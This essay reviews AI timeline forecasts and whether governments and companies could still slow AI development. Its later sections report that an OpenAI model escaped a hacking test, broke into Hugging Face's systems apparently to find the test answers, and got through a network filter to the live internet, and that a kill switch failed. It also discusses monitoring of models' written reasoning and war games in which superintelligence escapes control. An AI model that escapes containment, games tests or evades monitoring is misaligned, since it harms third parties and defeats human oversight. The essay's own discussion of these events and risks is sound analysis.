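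People often suspect that forecasters predict whatever would save them from dying. In 1993 Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, listed colleagues who had publicly predicted that people would copy their minds into computers, and found that the predicted dates matched the years in which the colleagues would turn 70. The claim that hopeful predictions fall just inside the predictor's lifetime became known as the Maes–Garreau law.

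In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined a larger set of 95 dated predictions about AI and found that they did not cluster just before the predictor's expected death. The dates were scattered widely, many well before it and many well after. Kurzweil, born in 1948, would be 97 in 2045. Vinge died in 2024, within the window he had predicted but before anything he would have recognized as the singularity.

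The law also does little to explain the forecasts for 2027. A 35-year-old could choose almost any year before 2070 and still expect to live to see the singularity, so wanting to see it is no reason to choose a date so soon. Many of the people who give the earliest dates also think AI may kill them, which makes wishful thinking a poor explanation. Their forecasts could still be biased in other ways, for example by spending all day with people who expect the same thing.

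### How *AI 2027* has done so far

The AI Futures Project made many checkable numerical predictions in its *AI 2027* scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) concluded that progress on those measures was about 65% as fast as predicted.

| What *AI 2027* predicted | What happened |
|---|---|
| 85% on the coding test SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
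| OpenAI's annualized revenue reaches $18 billion in 2025 | About $20 billion |
| A $500 billion valuation for the leading company by June 2025 | OpenAI reached it by October |
| Rapid growth in the length of coding task AI can do with 80% reliability | 1.04 times the intended pace, or 0.66 times the pace on the graph the group published, which contained an error |

The total depends on how you average the predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped them by category. Counting each prediction separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but they think this is a worse guide. They raised their own figure to about 75% in July.

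In August, Lifland and colleagues put the pace at 70% to 90%. Some of that rise may not reflect faster progress, because they had stopped counting old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, which had been among the worst misses. The scenario also made errors that a pace can't measure. It predicted that the Chinese government would merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which hadn't happened. The group's largest numerical error was overestimating public attention to AI.

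To turn a pace into a date, stretch the scenario. *AI 2027* appeared in April 2025 and describes AI going from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027, or from 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, that becomes

21/0.65 ≈ 32 months and 33/0.65 ≈ 51 months,

so the same events would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, they would run from about August 2027 to December 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, and on that basis moved the first of these ranges to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

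Stretching the timeline assumes that the scenario is right apart from its speed. But critics of *AI 2027* mostly object to the explosion in its final year, and so far the grades cover only the period before it. Good predictions about revenue and coding in 2025 are some evidence of understanding, because a group that had badly misunderstood AI would probably have got them wrong, but they are weak evidence about what happens once AI does the research. The most relevant result on that question is from November, when Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's effect on the pace of research was five months ahead of the scenario.

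### How two forecasters kept changing their minds

News reports in January 2026 suggested that Kokotajlo had moved his forecast for the end of the world to a later date. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), Lifland objected that several newspapers had compared the old most likely year with a new median. The piece also gives the history of both men's medians for AGI, which they now define as top-expert-dominating AI. The last row of the table uses the update that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April, which moved both medians about a year and a half earlier.

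| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

In 2018 Kokotajlo's median was around 2070. Both men have therefore moved by decades, and most of that movement came before *AI 2027*.

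Lifland moved his forecast earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025, counting two changes in 2024 that the table leaves out. If a forecaster reacts fully to each piece of news, the next change should be about equally likely to go either way, and five in the same direction would happen about once in 16 tries. He may therefore have reacted too little to each surprise. He has said that he deliberately leaned towards later dates in 2021 because people who work on AI safety are more likely than others to expect AI soon.

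The AI Futures Project moved its forecasts to later dates in 2025 and reported that this had more to do with improvements to its model than with new evidence. It had earlier overestimated how much AI would speed up research before coding was fully automated. Lifland had also lengthened his forecast in July, partly because METR's trial found that AI was slowing experienced programmers down.

In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his forecast earlier, partly because of new data. METR's measurements suggested that the length of coding task AI could complete was doubling about every four months, rather than every five and a half as he had previously estimated. He also changed his guess about what an automated coder would need to do. He had thought it would need to complete tasks that take a person three years, but after seeing Claude Opus 4.6 he reduced that to one year. Going from one year to three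 takes about 1.6 doublings, or six months at the new rate, so roughly a third of the change in his date for an automated coder came from this new guess.

By August, Lifland and colleagues were using three methods, based on the length of coding tasks, how much AI speeds up programmers, and AI companies' revenue. Kokotajlo was struck that all three gave him nearly the same date, and became slightly more confident. But he had chosen the inputs to each method himself, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, and the group acknowledges that it may have been unconsciously biased. In the same update, the group decided that its future forecasts would assume that nobody slows AI down. Some earlier forecasts didn't assume this, so the old and new dates are not quite comparable.

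None of this makes the two men bad forecasters, and they are easier to learn from than people who don't publish their old numbers or change them when the evidence changes. But their medians moved by about two to four years during 2025 and then back by a year and a half within three months, before the much larger change in November. Any one of these dates is likely to move by a couple of years before a plan based on it is finished.

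### Who has been right lately

Most forecasters have expected AI to improve more slowly than it has. Todd compared predictions from the previous 18 months with results and found that the general public and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) had underestimated AI the most. AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, so it would have been reasonable to expect anything they promised in six months to take six to 18 months.

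The forecasts were furthest off on mathematics. In December 2024 AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, surveyed more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. OpenAI's system solved one in September 2026, about 28 years earlier. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. He had also forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, by the end of 2026, but it scored 94% that September.

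Todd blames part of his error on not knowing in early 2025 whether the faster progress of the previous year would last. He often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued.

Forecasts have missed in both directions. In a survey of predictions for 2025, forecasters expected AI to reach 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, but it reached 81%. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, this group was about right on benchmarks overall, too low on revenue and too high on public attention. Todd guessed that the leading AI companies would be earning $225 billion a year by the end of 2026, which looks too high. Most forecasters correctly expected that AI would have had little visible effect on GDP or employment by now.

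Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared the accuracy of people who expected human-level AI by 2030 with that of people who expected it later. Those who expected it later did very slightly better, but the difference was small enough to be chance. People such as Lifland and Erdil can make similar predictions about next year's test scores and still disagree by decades about what those scores lead to.

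The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers predictions that 169 people made in 2022 about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate on the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that both groups underestimated AI progress on three well-known tests, which covered mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

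### What the surveys ask

Surveys of researchers and forecasters give later dates than the AI Futures Project does, but the dates answer quite different questions.

| Who answered, and when | What had to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| 2,778 AI researchers, October 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | 2047 |
| The same researchers | Machines can do every occupation | 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists, assuming it does so before 2100 | 2050 |
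| Superforecasters on the same panel | The same | 2047 |
| Users of Metaculus and Manifold, December 2025 | AGI arrives | 2030 |

The first two rows come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, the largest of AI Impacts' surveys. Its forecast date for AI outperforming people at every task was 13 years earlier than in a similar survey a year before. Either AI had changed a great deal in that year, or many of the researchers held their opinions only loosely.

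The form of the question matters as well as the definition. A survey can ask for the chance that something happens within 20 years, or for the year by which it has a 50% chance of happening. A person with a settled view should give consistent answers to both, but in AI Impacts' surveys, the answers of people asked for a chance have tended to imply later dates than those of people asked for a year. The AI Futures Project calls these effects huge and cites them as a reason not to rely on expert surveys.

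The panel's figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a professional who is better than 90% of their colleagues, in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system had to outperform them on at least 90% of the useful tasks that don't require physical work, and cost no more than five times as much as a person. An AI that automated all research at Anthropic would fail this test if it were a poor lawyer or if Anthropic kept it to itself.

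The 2050 date also leaves out the people's doubts that AGI will come this century. The median expert gave an 80% chance that it would happen before 2100, with 2050 as the median date if it did and a 75% chance by 2065. To find the date by which there is an even chance overall, look for the year when the conditional chance reaches

0.50/0.80 = 62.5%,

which is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, or about 2057. This is only approximate, because the median answers to separate questions need not fit together. But including the condition in the question seems to bring the headline date forward by about seven years.

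In an earlier wave, the institute asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the world most resembled a scenario of rapid AI progress. The average expert answered 23%. The institute at first mistakenly reported this as a 23% probability of the scenario, and corrected it after a critic objected, as readers discuss under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. The two measures differ because someone could be sure that progress would be moderate and still expect a quarter of the panel to call it rapid.

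The panel has also been raising its estimates. Both surveys, in mid-2025 and spring 2026, asked how much AI will matter by 2040 on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and the rise of humans is a 10. Among people who answered both times, the average rating rose by 0.2 points for experts and 0.4 for superforecasters. In the later survey, the median expert expected the longest coding task AI could complete with 80% reliability to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. METR measured 3.1 hours while the survey was still open. The panel answered before OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem and METR published its report on Anthropic, so its dates may well be earlier by now.

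Users of forecasting platforms expect AGI much sooner. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project cited a combination of Metaculus and Manifold forecasts that gave AGI an even chance of arriving by 2030. They choose to take part, often because they follow AI closely, which could make them better informed or more easily excited. Here too, forecasts depend on how AGI is defined. Metaculus's main question on general AI requires, among other things, a system that can assemble a complicated model car from instructions. In 2020, Lifland's median forecast for an easier Metaculus question, about "weakly general" AI, was 2041.

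### What interest rates would show

Investors who expect explosive growth have a financial reason to act on it, so their behaviour might be more informative than a survey. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued in 2023 that real interest rates, which are rates after inflation, would be higher if investors expected either explosive growth or death from AI. People who expect to be much richer in ten years, or to be killed by AI, have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow, so lenders would demand higher rates.

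Economists' standard formula is

*r* = *ρ* + *θg*,

where *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* (rho) is how impatient people are, *g* is the growth rate of consumption, and *θ* (theta) is how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If *ρ* is 1% and *θ* is 1, growth of 2% gives an interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives a rate of 31%.

Long-term rates also depend on how likely investors think the explosion is. Suppose they are sure that growth will be 2% a year for the next four years, but think it might then either jump to 30% or stay at 2%. The table shows the resulting real interest rate on a ten-year loan.

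| Chance of explosive growth after four years | Ten-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| None | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.8% |
| 20% | 4.8% |
| 50% | 8.2% |
| Certain | 19.8% |

A small chance of explosive growth has little effect on interest rates. Even if growth became infinite, a 10% chance of it happening within ten years would add only about one percentage point to the ten-year rate, because a promise to pay a dollar in ten years would still be worth at least 90% of its usual price.

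Ten-year US government bonds that protect against inflation paid roughly 2% in 2025. A rough guide to rates since then is the 5.75% interest on most of the debt for Anthropic's data centres, which is perhaps 3% after inflation and includes some compensation for the risk of default. Rates would be much higher if investors as a group thought explosive growth by the early 2030s had a 50% chance. Current rates are compatible with a 10% chance, but its effect would be hard to notice among other changes. Between 2021 and 2023, for example, the ten-year real rate rose by about three points, mainly because central banks were fighting inflation.

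High share prices don't contradict this, because investors can expect AI companies to be very profitable without expecting the whole economy to explode.

The bond market could be wrong, as nearly everyone was about mathematics. The few investors who expect an explosion have too little money to move a market that large. Those who expect a boom can borrow at today's rates and buy shares that would soar, but those who expect to die would gain only the chance to spend the borrowed money first. Rates might also rise less than the formula implies if most of the new wealth went to a few owners of AI companies, because ordinary savers would then have little reason to save less.

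## Whether governments and companies could still change the course

Most of the early forecasts assume that nobody slows AI down on purpose. Companies and governments may well refuse to, but the decision would still be open because they could change their minds.

In 2026 governments and companies took several decisions that would have seemed unlikely a year earlier. OpenAI twice stopped training some of its best models, and the US government made Anthropic withdraw two of its own. Each interruption lasted less than three weeks.

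### What the companies have done

OpenAI's first pause came after one of its models escaped from the test environment during a hacking test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The model was apparently looking for the test's answers. Hugging Face noticed the attack and told OpenAI. Around the same time, OpenAI found early evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability defined in the company's safety policy.

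On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on the latest models the company meant to release. The largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI used the time to secure its research systems and extend its monitoring, which uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. Under the new procedure, described in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), staff must pause a run if they can't show within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm.

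The second pause was broader. On 20 September an OpenAI model that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web found a gap in the network filter and reached a public chatbot on the live internet. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI stopped that run and then all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the pause ended on 1 October. According to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, the company had barred internet access during frontier training by the time it announced the restart later in October. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a kill switch failed. OpenAI now has a central system that can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an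 order.

So a company can still stop its most valuable work at short notice. But OpenAI stopped to fix particular security faults and started again once it had fixed them. That is much easier than stopping for years while competitors carry on.

Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally in February 2026. The organizers of a November statement calling it "not a safe AI company" cited that decision, according to The Next Web. In August, Anthropic said it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's pause. A month later, Anthropic's chief executive asked the whole industry to slow down, so the company may still be willing to pause if others do too. It can also still pause alone, but outsiders have less reason to expect that without a commitment.

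### What governments can already do

A June 2026 executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the US government access to top models up to 30 days before release, but disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

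Kokotajlo finds this encouraging. In *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July, he points out that the administration had opposed all sorts of AI regulation and then very quickly did the opposite.

The European Commission has had formal powers since 2 August to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine a company up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web. In early December, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month.

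Most of these powers apply to models that companies release. An intelligence explosion would come from models that a company uses for its own research, and withdrawing a model from customers could free up chips for that research. Some lawyers argue that the EU law's research exemption puts internal testing outside the Commission's authority. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its European and Californian duties, covers internal use only in some cases, where the risk is that a model gets around human oversight.

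### Bills that might arrive too late

Three major proposals in Congress would go further. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by 4 December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
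- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to dealing with automated research, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Such a delay isn't unusual. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 requiring annual audits of large AI developers, but the audits don't begin until 2028.

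The table compares the 18-month delay with three dates. Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027. In July, Kokotajlo's median for full automation of AI research was the end of 2028. Erdil's median for full automation of all work is 2040, which the table treats as mid-2040.

| President signs the bill | Most measures start | Milestone at the end of 2027 | Milestone at the end of 2028 | Milestone in mid-2040 |
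|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | July 2028 | 6 months too late | 6 months early | 12 years early |
| January 2028 | July 2029 | 18 months too late | 6 months too late | 11 years early |
| January 2029 | July 2030 | 30 months too late | 18 months too late | 10 years early |

The first row describes something close to impossible. Bills that the present Congress hasn't passed expire when the new one meets in January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both houses, but they will still need President Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto.

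A law that takes effect after a milestone could matter if people are still in control by then. Congress could also shorten the delay, and the June order shows that a president can act without waiting for Congress. But if the decisive period is 2027, governments would have to rely mainly on existing powers and on the companies themselves. If it comes in 2040, they would have time to pass a law, find that it works badly and replace it.

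### Plan A

The most detailed proposal for a long delay is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026. Like *AI 2027*, it is a scenario, but it describes what the group recommends, not what it expects. In it, the American and Chinese governments act together and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote it, told Axios (*First look*, 2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

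The scenario begins with a US president who, in 2028 or 2029, offers China a deal that bans runaway automated AI research. The two governments don't trust each other, so the plan relies on controlling chips, which only a few companies can design or make. Both countries inspect those companies and tell them to supply only licensed customers. They find existing chips through customer records and data centres' heavy electricity use. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing to the scenario, gives the group's estimate that the governments could find 98.5% of existing chips.

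The chips would then go to registered data centres that the other side can inspect, where monitoring devices would show what kind of work the chips were doing. Alexander thinks the devices will take another year or two to develop, and the group expects them to add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of a new data centre. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from Oxford University, is a little more cautious, and finds that governments could probably verify rules for AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.

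Companies also have to publish what happens in the data centres where they train AI, though customers' conversations stay private. Kokotajlo prefers this to monthly visits from auditors, who might miss something between visits or mistake a dangerous experiment for harmless safety research. Rival companies reading the published logs would have the expertise to notice such problems and a motive to complain. Publication also helps other companies and countries catch up, so nobody builds an overwhelming lead.

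AI keeps improving up to a limit that both governments raise together. In the mid-2030s they stop raising it, at roughly top-expert-dominating AI. They then run enormous numbers of these systems in secured data centres, where AI from other companies monitors them, and many of the systems work on making superintelligence safe. The pause can continue if this work takes longer than expected.

The last part of Plan A covers what happens if the agreement collapses. The world would have far more chips by then, so a renewed race would be faster than the one the agreement stopped. The plan therefore lets each country destroy the other's new data centres. Each country's new chips might stop working unless the other kept sending them a code. Or the US might build its data centres in Mongolia and China might build in Canada, so that each could seize the other's data centres without attacking its home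 territory. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) had already proposed a related form of deterrence, in which a country that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt.

### Could the agreement hold?

China could still hide some chips, but Kokotajlo has a good reply to people who think this ruins the plan. If 1.5% of the chips are hidden, the legal projects have about 66 times as many. Anyone who thinks the hidden chips could produce superintelligence in two years should expect the legal ones to produce it much sooner if no agreement limited them, which makes the present race even more alarming.

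The group is more worried about politics. In the comments under Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a reply on the team's behalf puts the chance that a secret project reaches top-expert-dominating AI undetected before 2040 at around 10%, and the chance that the agreement collapses or seriously weakens by then at more like 50%. If the risk is the same each year for ten years, that is about 7% a year. Alexander's historical examples suggest this figure is reasonable. The START nuclear treaties between the US and Russia lasted for decades, while the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years.

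Even a working agreement needs a way to settle disputes. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that Plan A explains in detail how governments would see what everyone is doing, but has no procedures for deciding what to allow. Similarly, Kokotajlo's greatest concern is that regulators may approve something dangerous even though they can see it.

The authors put the chance that Plan A, or something like it, will happen at 5% to 20%. Even if it did, Kokotajlo thinks there would be roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe. He recommends it because he thinks the alternatives are worse.

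### If we slow down, China won't

Some people argue that an American slowdown would give China time to catch up and perhaps take the lead, and that this would be more dangerous than the race.

Kokotajlo replies that much of China's progress comes from copying American methods, training on the output of American models, and using leaked secrets, so slowing the US would slow China too. He now thinks the US should regulate its own companies first and then approach China. One of his tentative ideas is to make AI companies use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and only 20% for research and training. He guesses they now use about half for research and training, and thinks the change might slow progress by 25% to 50%.

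This reply works best while China is behind. A country that copies the leader slows down as it catches up. Once China had caught up, it could do its own research, and a US slowdown would no longer slow it. A ten-year delay would therefore probably need China's agreement.

Such an agreement may be hard to reach. Kokotajlo thinks Chinese leaders probably don't take the risk of losing control of AI very seriously and believe that time is on their side. Mowshowitz cites one critic who thinks China might accept equality but not an agreement that keeps it behind, and another who thinks the US will insist on staying ahead. If both critics are right, no agreement is possible, at least until one government becomes more frightened.

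### What a delay would cost

Critics also point out that slowing AI would slow cures and economic growth. Alexander takes this objection seriously, saying that preventing technological progress has historically been one of the worst possible bets. He adds that a long delay would leave people exposed to other dangers that AI might help with, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war.

He answers that progress under Plan A would still be very fast. In its scenario, the economy at times doubles in about a year, and AI cures cancer by 2035. But this answer only holds if the group is right about what AI can do. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten argues that if AI were only going to produce some useful inventions, slowing it down would delay them for no reason. Alexander accepts that in that case he is wrong about everything. Mowshowitz likewise thinks people who don't expect superintelligence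 soon should oppose anything like Plan A.

Whether to delay superintelligence depends heavily on the size of the risk, as a rough calculation shows. About 60 million people die each year. If safe superintelligence would prevent half of those deaths, a ten-year delay would lead to 300 million more deaths, or nearly 4% of the people now alive. Counting only people alive today, the delay is justified if it reduces the chance that AI kills everyone by more than about four percentage points. Kokotajlo thinks AI systems would more likely than not turn on people under present conditions, so for him the case for delay is clear. Someone who puts the whole risk at 2% should oppose the delay. The calculation leaves out future generations, which would favour delay, and any cures a slower programme produced along the way, which would reduce the number of deaths caused by delay.

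Erdil thinks it is too early to pause. Patel gave his debate with Kokotajlo the subtitle "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." If political support for a pause will last only a few years, it makes sense to save it for when it matters most, but the danger is waiting too long. In many of the roughly 100 war games that Kokotajlo's group has run, the US and China agreed to shut down AI, but usually after a superintelligent system had escaped their control.

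### More chips, less time

The most technical objection is that chips would pile up during a pause and make the eventual explosion faster. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* compares this to holding back a fire while filling the city with firewood.

The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. In Plan A, computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would then take

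365/5² ≈ 15 days in 2033, and 365/5⁴ ≈ 0.6 days in 2040.

The same estimate applies to shorter pauses. The world's AI computing power recently grew about 2.6-fold in a year. If it grew as much again during a one-year pause in software research, an explosion that would have taken 12 months would take about six. It would finish six months later than without the pause, but people would have only half as long to react once it began.

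Plan A would deter cheating by threatening to destroy the chips, but Forethought doubts that anyone would carry out the threat. Nuclear deterrence works because a country expects retaliation if it attacks. Here, a country that punished a cheat would expect to lose its own data centres in return, so fear of retaliation discourages the punishment rather than the cheating. To prevent quick rebuilding, it would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would be most of the physical economy. Kokotajlo wants the damage to be severe so that governments don't use the threat in ordinary trade disputes. He thinks a government would still accept that damage to stop something it feared more. That might be true of a government sure that it was about to lose everything, but a cheat would try to keep it unsure, and a government that hesitated for even a few days might act too late.

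Forethought leans towards stopping the growth in chips first and letting software improve slowly. This would remove most of the fuel for rapid AI progress, and governments could change their minds later, since it is easier to build more data centres than to persuade people to destroy existing ones. But better software is easier to steal than chips, which would help secret projects. The software may also be harder to make safe, because a big model that reasons in readable text is easier to check than a small, clever one that doesn't. Forethought isn't sure which approach is safer, and thinks the AI Futures Project isn't either.

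The objection is serious for Plan A, but it doesn't apply to a pause that also stops the growth in chips, and it matters little for a pause of a few weeks.

### When a delay changes the outcome

A pause improves the outcome only if people use the time well, for example to find out how to make AI safe or to write rules about who controls it. If the same companies then continue with the same methods under the same rules, the pause has only delayed the outcome. OpenAI made good use of its August pause on a small scale, coming out of it with better monitoring.

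Delay can also make things worse. Forethought worries that Plan A would bring China close to the US in chips and give it all the published research, so that if the agreement failed, China might win the race, leaving a single dictator ruling the world. Some measures could change the outcome with hardly any delay. For example, publishing how companies train their models would make it harder to hide a secret loyalty in one.

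### Signs that people are losing the ability to intervene

Congress could vote down all three bills and pass them a year later, so their failure wouldn't be good evidence that it is too late. It would be more worrying if a company ordered a model to stop and the order didn't work, or if companies kept learning about their own models' behaviour from the victims, as OpenAI did from Hugging Face. OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading their written reasoning, but research at Anthropic and elsewhere has found that such reasoning doesn't always accurately show what a model is trying to do. If it became less informative and nothing replaced it, the company might not know when to order a model to stop.

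Dependence on AI would be another sign that the course could no longer be changed. A government order kept Anthropic's best models off the market for 19 days in June. If hospitals, banks and the army came to rely on a model so heavily that the government had to reverse a similar order within hours, the government could no longer withdraw that model in practice.

International agreements could become impossible for a more practical reason, which is that nobody could verify compliance. Kokotajlo worries that chip smuggling could leave even the Chinese government unsure where its chips are, and so unable to prove that it was keeping an agreement it meant to keep. Verification would also get harder if training took less computing power. Alexander points out that once a computer that a university might own can train a dangerous model, inspectors can no longer find everyone who might do it. Researchers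 can now estimate both the share of chips that governments can't locate and the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability, years before either makes an agreement impossible.
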